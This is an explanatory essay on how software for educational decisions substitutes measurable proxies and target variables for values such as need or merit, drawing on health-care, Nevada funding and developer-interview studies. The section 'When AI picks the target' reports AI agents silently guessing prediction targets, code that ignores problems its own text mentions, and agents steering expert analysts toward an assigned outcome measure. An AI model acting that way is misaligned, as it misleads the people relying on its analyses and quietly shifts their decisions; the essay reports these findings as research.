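# Value proxies and normative criteria in AI systems used for educational decisions

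## Measures that stand in for educational values

Schools, universities and education ministries use software to help decide how to treat individual students. Some programs flag pupils who look likely to drop out. Others mark essays, sort applications, match children to schools or choose when a learner moves to the next topic. Most predict or maximise something a computer can count, such as exam passes, on-time graduation or agreement with a human marker. These counts stand in for things such as learning or need, which are harder to record and which people define differently.

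A *value proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system uses in place of an educational or social good. Value proxies are older than computers. An exam mark is one, and so is eligibility for free school meals when a government uses it to decide which schools get extra money. Software applies the same proxy to every student at once, sometimes across a whole state, and teachers and families may never learn who chose it. Six kinds of decision now depend on such software:

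| Decision | Usual value proxy | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging students for extra help | Predicted chance of failing, dropping out or missing on-time graduation | Need for help |
| Marking written work | Agreement with the scores of human markers | Quality of writing |
| Awarding grades when no exam takes place | Fit with the results of earlier year groups | What the student achieved |
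| Admitting applicants | Resemblance to past successful applicants, or predicted grades | Merit or promise |
| Assigning pupils to schools | Share of families who get a school high on their list | Fair access to good schools |
| Advancing a learner to new material | Estimated chance that the learner knows a skill, judging by right and wrong answers | Understanding |

Each pairing of a measure with a value is open to question. Eynon, in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*, points out that a correct answer does not straightforwardly amount to knowledge. Past admissions decisions are a poor guide to merit if the people who made them were prejudiced. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that used its old admission files to build a program for sorting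 applicants in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, much as the school's selectors had.

### From an aim to a decision

Suppose a secondary school has twelve places for after-school maths tutoring and 180 pupils in the year group. The head wants the places to go to "those who need it". The school buys software that ranks pupils by their predicted risk of failing the end-of-year exam, and offers the places to the top twelve. Turning the head's phrase into a list of names involves many choices, and most of them are partly judgements about what matters, not just technical decisions.

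The aim already contains value judgements, because it assumes that tutoring is the right kind of help and that the school should ration it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an organisation might serve its goals better by adding resources than by refining how it chooses who gets the few it has.

"Need" then has to be defined. It is a *construct*, something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which proposes that computer scientists borrow the idea from the social sciences, gives socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as examples. For a pupil, needing help might mean being far behind now, being likely to fail without it, having nobody at home who can explain fractions, or standing to gain a lot from an hour with a tutor. These meanings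 select different children, and choosing one is a judgement about what the school owes its pupils.

A predictive model cannot learn from a construct, so its developer picks a *target variable*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it might be whether earlier pupils scored below 40 per cent in the final maths exam. That choice gives the exam more weight than coursework, and maths more weight than reading or attendance. It also puts a pupil who scores 41 per cent in the same category as one who scores 95.

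The developer next fits a model to the records of earlier pupils, finding the combinations of marks, absences and other details that went with failing. Somebody decides which details to include. A pupil's postcode may make the forecast more accurate, but some parents would object to its use. A less obvious choice is how to treat past pupils who received help. If the weakest pupils in previous years all had a tutor and passed, the model will rank the next weak pupil as low risk. Liu and colleagues warn that models that learn from pooled records without separating out earlier help can go wrong as soon as the help changes.

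The result is a score, say 0.62 for one pupil and 0.58 for another. It measures risk, while the purpose of a tutoring place is to do some good, and the two can come apart. Take two invented pupils. Asha has an 80 per cent chance of failing without tutoring and 75 per cent with it. Ben's chances are 45 per cent without and 15 per cent with. A ranking by risk gives the place to Asha, and a ranking by benefit gives it to Ben. In the notation that Liu and colleagues use, Y(0) is a person's outcome without help, Y(1) is the outcome with help, and X is what the institution knows about the person. The two rules are then:

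- targeting by risk: help those for whom the expected value of Y(0), given X, is worst;
- targeting by benefit: help those for whom the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), given X, shows the largest improvement.

The rules agree only if the people at highest risk are also those whom help would benefit most. This has to be checked empirically, and it is not always true. Liu and colleagues describe a study of an American scheme that sent unemployed people to compulsory training according to how long the state expected them to stay on benefits. Expected time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. There is still a case for ranking by risk. Many people think the worst off should come first even where help achieves less, and the effect of help is much harder to estimate than risk, since nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without a tutor. Liu and colleagues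 accept both points, and ask institutions to defend their choice openly and to give moral reasons where those are the reasons for it.

A cut-off turns scores into a list of pupils. At the imagined school, the budget sets the cut-off at twelve places. Elsewhere, it may come from weighing the mistake of missing a pupil who then fails against that of giving a place to one who would have passed anyway. Nevada put its cut-off into law. According to the research organisation WestEd (2025), Nevada was the first US state to use a machine-learning indicator of student need in its funding formula. The statute, reproduced in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, defines an "at-risk" pupil as one among the fifth of pupils who most need help to graduate. Some pupils outside that fifth also need help, and the department's *At-Risk Definition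 History* lists the cut-off among the topics for future consideration.

When somebody finally acts on the list, a teacher may want to remove one name and add another, and the school has to decide how much her objection counts. Practice varies widely. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers mostly ignored the software's recommendations. Zuiderveen Borgesius worries that officials with little time will instead approve whatever the computer suggests.

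The head could instead have written down that places go to the pupils likely to gain most and, when two would gain equally, to the one with less help at home. That would be a *normative criterion*, a stated standard for what makes one decision or outcome better or fairer than another. By buying the ranking, the school has in effect adopted a standard too, roughly "the more likely a pupil is to score below 40, the sooner she gets a place", but nobody has had to state it or defend it to a parent.

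### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example of a target variable's effects comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions more appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product's inputs, scores and outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The software's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its target variable was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

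The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because of barriers to care and, the researchers suggest, how the health system treats them. The score therefore understated Black patients' illness, even though it predicted spending accurately and the developers had left race out of the data. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

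Doctors who reviewed the scores enrolled slightly more Black patients than the scores alone would have, but far fewer than a model that predicted illness would have. Changing the target variable helped more. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health. On the manufacturer's national data, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

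The programmes exist partly to save money, so Obermeyer and colleagues describe cost as a reasonable choice. For an insurer that cared only about spending, future cost would have been close to what it wanted to know. The problem arose because people read the score as a measure of who was sick.

### Measurement gaps and value disagreements

A value proxy can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. One is a *measurement gap*, where the proxy fails to track a construct whose meaning is agreed. For example, a developer who wants to take dyslexia into account may use the diagnoses in school records, but Eynon notes that schools and clinics diagnose it at different rates depending on a pupil's social background. Even if everyone agrees on what dyslexia is, the records miss some of the children who have it.

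A *value disagreement* is a dispute about which good matters, how much, or for whom, and better measurement would not settle it. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar distinction. They write that arguments over how to measure an agreed idea are about measurement, while arguments over which idea to measure are "debates about values", which people should treat as such rather than hide in mathematics that those affected cannot easily follow.

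Nevada has had both problems with the same policy. The state used to direct extra money according to eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals. Education Week (2024) reports wide agreement that this was an imprecise proxy for need, which is a complaint about a measurement gap. The replacement, the Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score, uses attendance, behaviour and other school records to estimate whether a pupil is on course to graduate with their year group. It also has measurement gaps, because it is based on less data when a school leaves records incomplete or a pupil arrives from a state that does not use the same records system. Fuller records would narrow these gaps.

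The larger dispute is over which pupils count as needy. According to the Nevada Department of Education, the state treated 247,286 pupils as at risk in the 2022 fiscal year and paid $243 for each. In 2024, under the GRAD score, it treated 63,325 as at risk and paid $3,137 for each. The total more than tripled, to about $199 million, but went to roughly a quarter as many children. *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm*, by New America, a Washington think tank, objects that hundreds of thousands of low-income pupils no longer receive the supplement. Part of that objection rests on a factual claim, that poorer pupils cost more to educate well, which evidence can support or undermine. But even if the score predicted graduation perfectly, a poor pupil who was going to graduate anyway would get nothing. Whether that is right depends on whether the money is meant to get pupils to graduation or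 to make up for poverty, which cannot be determined from the state's records.

This thought experiment provides a general test, which is whether people would still disagree if the measurement were flawless. Data can show what happens to pupils under each rule, but not which result a school ought to prefer. Two governors could accept every figure about Asha and Ben and still disagree about who should have the tutor.

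Even for a measurement gap, more data helps only if it is the right kind. The health-care manufacturer repeated the researchers' analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, because the additional records still measured cost. The gap narrowed only once the target variable included health. The two problems also overlap somewhat, since Jacobs and Wallach stress that measurement itself involves values. For example, deciding how many undiagnosed dyslexic pupils a school should tolerate missing is largely a value judgment.

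### Why institutions use proxies

Replacing the ranking with teachers' judgement or older official rules usually means exchanging one set of proxies for another. Teachers cannot see need directly either, so they infer it from homework, behaviour and conversations at the school gate, which each teacher may weigh differently. Older official rules have similar problems. Liu and colleagues cite research on priority categories for American housing vouchers, which found a loose mix of ideas about the deserving poor, local ties and health needs, with no formal statement of what the vouchers were meant to achieve.

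Explicit measures have the advantage of consistency. A standard assessment can be better than first come, first served, or the discretion of whichever official handles the file. But a formula applied uniformly can still give unreliable results if the measure is unstable. Many US school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

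Comparability matters more the further the decision is from the classroom. A teacher may know her own thirty pupils well but nothing about those in the next town. A state that divides a budget among hundreds of schools needs a figure that means roughly the same thing in all of them, which teachers' impressions do not provide.

Numbers also make it easier to hold an institution to account. A parent or an auditor can check whether a school followed its ranking, which is much harder with a head teacher's hunch. *Algorithmic Systems in Education* (Quay-de la Vallee and Duarte, 2019), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, advises schools to document what they intend a system to achieve and to audit it regularly. Documenting the intended aim is the part of this advice that concerns values. A school that audits only whether staff followed the ranking will not learn whether the ranking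 served the pupils who needed help.

Cost is another reason for using proxies, and probably the main one. Interviewing 180 pupils and their families would take weeks of skilled work, while exam results and attendance are already in the database. Liu and colleagues observe that institutions mostly collect data for their own administration. Hospitals have spending figures because they send bills, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* calls past spending a common benchmark for medical need. Developers in education work under the same constraint. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care and found them making do with the limited data available.

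## How developers choose what a system predicts

When a school buys software that ranks its pupils, someone else has usually already chosen the target variable. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists who had made such choices, eight in education and seven in health care. In hour-long interviews between September and December 2023, each described a past project and then worked on an invented one. For most of those in education, the invented project was an early warning system, a tool that flags students predicted to fail, drop out or leave. It was meant to find pupils aged about 15 who would not reach basic proficiency in subjects such as reading and maths. The available outcomes were dropping out, a final-year average of C-minus or below, suspension or expulsion, and course completion. None of these measures proficiency directly, and developers often face the same limitation in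 real projects.

In textbook measurement, researchers define what they want to know, design a test for it and then collect data. The interviewees mostly worked in the opposite direction, starting from the records they had. They drafted a prediction task, looked for faults and revised it until it seemed good enough. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

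The interviewees judged a possible target on five criteria. Validity is how well the target captures the construct. Predictive performance is how closely a model's forecasts match the recorded outcomes. Simplicity is how easily a team can explain and maintain the model, and portability is how easily the definition transfers to another school or region. Resource requirements are the money, staff time and data the target needs. All five criteria take the construct as given, so a target could do well on all of them and still serve an aim that many parents would reject.

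When a target fell short, the developers had five ways of changing it:

| Strategy | What the developer does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Borrows a target from earlier projects | College grades above a set average, for admissions |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one | "Work ethic", from grades and test scores |
| Swapping | Replaces an outcome that fails a criterion | Kidney problems instead of heart problems, as the complication of diabetes to predict |
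| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a trusted, costly one | Reading ability, from an early lesson in an online program |
| Refining | Adjusts a definition after looking at misclassified cases | Diseases in pets, redefined with vets over 20 to 30 rounds |

### Grades, work ethic and engagement

One developer, working on a model to inform university admissions, suggested predicting whether an applicant's college grade point average (GPA) would exceed 3.0, roughly a B on the American four-point scale, because other teams had used this target for similar models. Borrowing a target saves time and lets a team compare its results with earlier ones, but the team also adopts a judgement it has not made itself, in this case that a promising applicant is one who will get Bs. Under this target, a student who would get a 3.1 by picking easy courses counts as a success, while one who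 would graduate with a 2.9 while supporting a family does not. The records also cover only people whom a college admitted, since nobody else has a college GPA. The developer knew that borrowing could cause problems of this kind. Another interviewee had adopted the standard accuracy measure for essay scoring and found that the resulting model almost never gave full marks.

The "work ethic" target was more inventive. Its developer wanted to predict the academic work ethic of first-year college students from their high-school records, and thought that grades alone mixed effort with other things. The solution was to treat scores on the SAT or ACT, the American admissions tests, as a sign of what a student knew, and to use a regression to predict the grades that such a student would normally get. Work ethic was the gap:

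work ethic = actual GPA − GPA predicted from test scores

Suppose the regression predicts a GPA of 2.9 for an SAT score of 1000, 3.3 for 1200 and 3.7 for 1400. Dana has a score of 1400 and a GPA of 3.4, so her measured work ethic is −0.3. Eli has a score of 1000 and a GPA of 3.1, so his is +0.2. Now suppose a private test coach raised Dana's score by 200 points. Without the coach, her measured work ethic would have been +0.1 for the same schoolwork. An evening job, an illness or a school that marks harshly would also lower the figure.

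The developer had some evidence for the measure. While teaching an introductory class, the developer noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions closely matched who stayed in college and graduated. The link with graduation is weaker evidence than it looks, because money trouble could both lower a student's grades and make her leave. The measure's name also matters, because "poor work ethic" implies that the student is at fault, while "grades lower than test scores would suggest" could prompt a college to ask what is going on in her life.

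A third developer wanted to measure how engaged students were with a learning product. Single signs of engagement can mislead, because a student who uses hints and still gets the answer wrong may be trying hard or just clicking through. The developer found that it took accuracy, response time and hint use together to tell which. To measure engagement as a whole, the developer built a latent variable model, which infers a hidden quantity from several visible ones. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, and asked what it was really measuring. The developer went back to a single outcome that the engineers and managers regarded as "hard data", while accepting that the model had advantages for validity. The engineers and managers had asked a reasonable question, but the model was supposed to evaluate their own features,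 and they doubted it when the results were disappointing.

### Firm on accuracy, flexible on validity

Guerdan and colleagues found that developers often tolerated weaknesses in validity if this made a model simpler or cheaper, especially when they thought the stakes were low. They were stricter about accuracy. Several had fixed cut-offs, and the developer of the work-ethic measure would go ahead with a project only if the model's AU-ROC reached 0.7.

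AU-ROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of other people it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. For a model that predicts dropout, the AU-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pupil who dropped out got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen pupil who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that scores 0.7 ranks such a pair correctly seven times in ten.

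The imbalance probably arises because accuracy comes as one number, while showing validity takes several kinds of evidence and some argument. As a result, developers tend to keep outcomes that are easy to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that a model using law-school applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades has an AU-ROC of 0.63 for above-median grades in the first year, 0.65 for grades overall and 0.76 for passing the bar exam. A team that required an AU-ROC of at least 0.7 would discard both grade outcomes and keep the bar exam. The law school would then be selecting people who are likely to get a licence, without anyone having argued that this matters more than doing well in its courses.

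Developers sometimes put validity ahead of accuracy. One health-care developer abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease because its data came only from patients who already looked ill to a doctor, while the clinic wanted to use it on everyone. But in several projects, Guerdan and colleagues saw what they call "standard erosion", in which a team lowered its standard for validity a little with each revision to gain accuracy or simplicity. They suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start. The study had only fifteen participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Teachers or managers may also have raised objections that the data scientists did not mention.

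### What education researchers objected to

In *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed fifteen education researchers and practitioners, each about one machine-learning paper. The nine papers came from a collection published between 2008 and 2019 and covered problems such as predicting dropout, scoring essays and sorting graduate applications.

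Ten of the fifteen interviewees criticised the papers' reliance on a single number. When a paper equated student success with graduating on time, for example, interviewees also wanted to know whether students stayed enrolled, were satisfied and had some idea of what to do next. One professor thought that researchers favoured short-term outcomes because they had better data on them, and that they did not explain why those outcomes mattered. A lecturer objected to a model that identified struggling pupils partly by a national standardised test. The lecturer thought the test measured pupils' opportunities in life more than what they had learned from the curriculum.

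A better test might address the lecturer's objection, but it would not fix the problem with a paper that proposed rating graduate applicants by how closely they resembled those admitted in the past. When asked whether this met educational needs, one interviewee replied, "Whose needs?" Academics would be glad to spend less time on applications, applicants would want a person to read what they had written, and a diversity officer would want to know who was getting in. Another interviewee suggested dropping the ratings and having the software summarise each application for admissions staff.

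Twelve of the fifteen raised the gap between predicting a problem and doing something about it. One mocked the effort put into predicting "62% instead of 61%" when nobody has help to offer the students concerned. Another described a state agency that left race out of its model because the small gain in accuracy was not worth the likely public anger, and thought an academic researcher would have kept it in. Public acceptance is a sensible thing for an agency to consider, but it is not among the five criteria that Guerdan and colleagues' data scientists described. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied research papers, though, and small gains in accuracy may matter more in those than in the products schools buy.

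### A test for predicting the wrong outcome

The law-school model had another AU-ROC, of 0.89, for whether an applicant was white. It had learned to predict first-year grades, and race was not among its inputs, yet its scores separated white from non-white applicants better than they separated strong students from weak ones. Coston offers a formal check for this, a test of *discriminant validity*, which is the requirement that a measure should not capture something it is not meant to. In the law-school case it works like this:

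1. The analyst names the permissible outcomes, here first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam, and an impermissible one, such as race or gender.
2. Using a group of students set aside for the purpose, she converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. The same score might become a 60 per cent chance of above-median grades and a 95 per cent chance of being white.
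3. For each student in a fresh group, she works out how wrong each probability was. One common penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what turned out to be true. A p of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a p of 0.5 costs 0.69.
4. She ranks each student's four penalties from smallest to largest, and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome over all students. If the model predicted all four equally well, the average would be about 2.5.
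5. She shuffles each student's penalties among the four outcomes many times, to see how high the average rank gets by chance. If the real average is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4 per cent. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent. A version that Coston had trained specifically to hide race also failed. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, because it compares predictions with grades.

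The 91 per cent is probably an overstatement. About 93 per cent of the people in the data are white, so a model that used no information about individuals and gave everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white would incur a penalty of only 0.07 for each white student, against 0.69 for a coin-toss guess about grades. Coston argues that converting the scores separately for each outcome removes such distortions, and that without this step the model would have passed the test for race. But another result suggests that some distortion remains. The model barely distinguished applicants in the highest income group from the rest, with an AU-ROC of 0.54, yet the test rated income as better predicted than grades for 92 per cent of students. Only about 8 per cent of applicants were in that group. The AU-ROC of 0.89 is better evidence that the scores track race, because it does not depend on how many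 applicants are white.

Even a flawless version of the test could not show which outcome developers should predict, because the analyst has to supply the lists of permissible and impermissible outcomes. Coston treats family income as impermissible for a law school, but a state directing money to poor children might want its score to track family income. The law school and the state could draw opposite conclusions from identical results. The test also gives no reason to prefer grades to the bar exam, since both are on the permissible list. When a model fails the test, Coston advises its developers to reconsider what they are predicting before they adjust anything else.

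### The case for making do

Developers have a good answer to some of these criticisms. One told Guerdan and colleagues, "you can't create data that don't exist." Collecting more data can also take up teaching time. A developer at a maths-tutoring company said they would not recommend extra tests for this reason, even if schools allowed them.

The same developer gave the best example of improvisation. The company wanted to know whether rewriting its material helped weak readers, but it had reading scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's work had shown that one early lesson was a good guide to reading ability, so the team trained a model to estimate test performance from how pupils worked through that lesson. The team checked the estimates against the scores it had, then applied the model more widely and found that the new material helped weak readers a great deal. The developer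 said that with unlimited data, the team would have collected test scores instead. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that making developers fix their target before seeing any results, as some researchers propose, would prevent discoveries like this one.

The reading measure is persuasive mainly because the team could check it against an independent test. The interviews do not compare improvised measures with planned ones, so the claim that improvising can work better rests on a few successes reported by the people involved. The claim also applies only when people agree on a goal but lack a way to measure it. Everyone at the company wanted to help weak readers, whereas a university still has to decide whether to look for students who get Bs.

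### When AI picks the target

Developers who improvise a prediction target need to examine the data closely and notice when the target is wrong. They now delegate part of this work to AI agents, which can write and run a whole analysis from a short request. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) gave five such agents prediction tasks in which either of two columns of data could have been the intended target. The agents chose the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of tasks, roughly the rate expected from guessing. More worryingly, their output never indicated that they were guessing. Letting the agents ask one question recovered much of the lost performance, but they were poor at detecting when they needed to ask.

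An agent may also answer an easier question than the one it was given, which *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls "target substitution". In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked AI models to write code that would predict how people would fare without help, using records in which some had received it. Pupils who pass because they had a tutor present a version of this problem, but none of the study's three settings was a school. When the request did not explain the problem, the newest models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled it correctly in 78 per cent of responses about job training, 23 per cent about child welfare and 2 per cent about health care. In more than half of the child-welfare responses, the accompanying text mentioned the problem but the code did not account for it.

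Plainly describing how the help affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions corrected almost all of the newest models' answers, but someone still has to know that the description is needed. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers randomly assigned each AI agent an outcome measure to favour. Ninety-two per cent of the expert analysts who worked with those agents chose the measure their agent favoured.

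## How a single measure hides disagreement about values

Whoever picks the outcome a system predicts or maximises also takes a position on what education is for. Because the choice looks technical, often nobody notices this, and the argument about values never takes place. A school or ministry can settle three disputes this way: which goods count, how to distribute them among people, and who has the authority to decide.

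### Three disputes in one number

A superintendent has two schools, one with mainly poor pupils and the other with mainly rich pupils and far better results. She can redraw the catchment areas to mix the pupils, or move money from the richer school to the poorer. Ladd, Loeb and colleagues use this example in *Evidence Should Inform But Not Drive Decision Making* to show that test scores are only part of what is at stake. Mixing the schools might also affect whether children learn to treat each other as equals, form close friendships and enjoy their childhood. If the superintendent compares her options by test scores alone, she in effect decides that none of this counts. She may do so unintentionally if scores are the only figures she has.

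Choosing a measure means choosing how much each pupil's progress matters. In an invented example, reading programme A adds 12 points to the scores of the stronger half of a class and nothing to those of the weaker half, while programme B adds 2 points for the stronger half and 8 for the weaker. A school that goes by the class average picks programme A, by 6 points to 5, while one that cares most about weak readers picks programme B. A school that goes by the share of pupils who score at least 40 picks whichever programme lifts more pupils to that score. Under that measure, a child's rise from 38 to 41 counts as a success, but a rise from 15 to 35 doesn't count. Philosophers have proposed explicit rules for comparing such distributions, but using an average or a pass rate already commits a school to a rule.

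People who agree on a measure can still disagree about who should choose it. A parent might think graduation is a good target but object that a software company chose it. The developer who suggested predicting college grades above 3.0, because other teams had done so, was helping to decide which students a university should want, a decision its academics normally make. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the philosopher Ricky Mouser describes a similar habit among AI researchers. He writes that most of them take their fairness metrics from popular earlier papers, and that some metrics have spread for "(essentially) socially random reasons". Because the metrics rest on conflicting ideas of fairness, picking one settles moral trade-offs before any ethicist or regulator is involved. Mouser presents this as an observation about the field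 and does not count cases.

### The weight on test scores

Suppose an education authority has to choose between two policies. Policy X raises test scores by 8 points and lowers pupils' sense of belonging at school by 2. Policy Y raises scores by 5 and belonging by 3. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the authority gives to scores, which leaves 1 − w for belonging. Then:

- value of X = 8w − 2(1 − w) = 10w − 2
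- value of Y = 5w + 3(1 − w) = 2w + 3

X wins only if 10w − 2 > 2w + 3, or w > 0.625. Compared with Y, X offers three more points of test scores and five fewer points of belonging. Anyone who prefers X must therefore value one point of test scores more than one and two-thirds points of belonging.

A system that records only scores has set w at 1. It ranks X above Y, by 8 to 5, and leaves out the loss of belonging. An official who would have chosen a weight of 0.9 gets the policy she wanted, but one who would have chosen 0.5 does not, because at that weight Y wins by 4 to 3. Neither official has to think belonging is worthless for this to happen. The parents of an unhappy pupil will also find it hard to object, because the authority has no data on how the policy affected belonging.

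Writing down a weight would help only if the authority also said what a point means. If its survey measured belonging on a scale with twice as many points, the same policies would score −4 and +6, and X would need a weight above about 0.77, even though nothing about the pupils had changed. A single weight also assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another. Some people would reject any policy that made children feel less at home at school, whatever it did for their marks, and no fixed value of w expresses that view.

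### Leaving something out and hiding it

A measure hides a disagreement about values when the people who rely on it or are affected by it cannot tell that someone chose between competing values, or wrongly believe that everyone agrees with the choice. This can happen without anyone intending it. Every measure leaves things out, but an omission alone does not hide a disagreement. An attendance register, for example, does not record whether pupils are happy, but this misleads nobody because nobody reads it as a record of happiness.

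It is easier to document that papers omit their values than that they mislead readers. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators read each title and abstract and labelled the behaviour that the researchers were aiming for. The most common label was "underspecified", though some papers may have been clearer in the full text. When Dönmez and Falenska read a selection more closely, they found that researchers often did not specify the values behind their work and rarely gave theoretical reasons for their design choices. The review does not show that these omissions misled anyone.

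The best-known complaint about educational measurement is also largely about what it omits. *Good education in an age of measurement* (Biesta, 2008) distinguishes technical validity, which a test has if it measures what its designers intend, from normative validity, which it has if it measures what people value. The danger is that people measure what is easy to measure and come to value that instead. Biesta, an educational theorist, leaves the aims of education open but thinks any account of them has to cover three functions. Qualification gives people the knowledge and skills to do things. Socialisation brings them into existing communities and traditions. *Subjectification*, Biesta's term, means becoming a person who can think and act with some independence from those traditions. A maths lesson can serve all three, since pupils learn to calculate, learn that their society prizes maths,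 and may learn to reason their way past received opinion. International league tables of test results deal mainly with qualification.

The organisers of those league tables say openly which subjects they test, so they do not conceal that the tables are incomplete. Biesta comes closer to alleging concealment when he discusses the word "effective". The word means only that a school reliably brings about some outcome, though it seems to express what the school values. Biesta therefore asks "Effective for what?" and "Effective for whom?" He also argues that many people treat it as common sense that achievement in language, science and maths matters most, and that this belief favours those who already benefit from the system. If so, a table of maths results looks neutral because its readers share an unexamined assumption. This is plausible, but the article does not compare how much people discussed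 the aims of education before and after league tables became common. Biesta also partly blames educators' shift to talking about "learning" and "learners", words that leave open what anyone should learn and why.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) helps to explain why such disputes do not end. It describes an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. Each team concentrates on a different quality, such as speed, direction, height or spin. The champions are the team that plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does, because they rank these qualities differently. A fine performance or a shrewd comment may give a wavering supporter good reason to change sides, but no general principle can settle the question for everyone.

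Gallie thinks that art, democracy and social justice resemble this championship. Each is a valued achievement that changes with circumstances and has several parts, which people can rank differently. People who use the word know that others use it differently, and all of them appeal to a shared model or tradition. Gallie adds that competition between these uses should plausibly help keep that model alive. He finds two rival accounts of social justice, one in which people get what they merit and another in which they co-operate so that everyone who takes part can live a decent life. A prize for the best exam results fits the first account, and free school meals fit the second. "Good education", which is not one of his examples, meets most of the conditions, although it would be hard to name a single model that everyone accepts.

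The rival supporters in Gallie's championship example know that they disagree, and he makes that knowledge part of his definition, so his argument is not evidence that a single measure hides disagreement. It does cast doubt on the popular remedy of adding more indicators. If good education is like the championship, more indicators will not produce a measure that everyone has to accept, because people will still rank the indicators differently.

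Gallie thought a points system would be difficult or impossible to run for the bowling game in his example. But an organiser could easily run one by timing the bowls and giving the title to the fastest team. Supporters of accurate bowling would know, at least for a few years, that they had lost an argument. Newcomers who had only seen teams ranked by speed might suppose that bowling had always been about speed. Gallie does not take the example this far, but extending it shows how a single measure could hide a dispute that used to be open.

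A factual claim can hide a value judgement. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claims* for statements such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being". These are empirical claims about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Researchers can test the claim about commuting, but they first have to decide whether well-being means feeling good, being satisfied with one's life or functioning well. Their decision can change the answer. Alexandrova cites an article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. "Tutoring improves pupils' outcomes" is also a mixed claim if "improves" means that the outcomes are better and not just higher.

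Alexandrova sees two dangers in such claims. *Imposition* happens when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they are studying have good reason to reject. *Inattention* happens when researchers fail to notice that they are making a value judgement. She repeats a remark that a UK Treasury economist reportedly made to a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Imposition can happen openly, as when a minister announces a target that teachers detest, but in cases of inattention the value judgement is hidden from everyone, including the person making it.

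In *Is Well-being a Number?*, published on The Brains Blog, Alexandrova more directly accuses psychometrics, the field that designs and checks psychological tests, of hiding value judgements by trying to turn the question of what well-being is into a technical one. Designers mostly check a new questionnaire against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. A good match shows that the two measures agree, but it doesn't show whether either measures the right thing.

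One remedy is to state the value judgement as a condition. A school could say, "If needing help means being likely to fail the exam, these twelve pupils need it most." Alexandrova, who traces the idea to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, argues that it would not keep values out of science. She says that value judgements come up throughout a study, and that researchers would have to set aside what they learn about values from the facts they study. Peters, replying to her, denies that rewriting mixed claims this way loses any knowledge. Whoever is right about science, the condition would be useful to a school, because parents who read it could see that somebody had chosen what counts as needing help.

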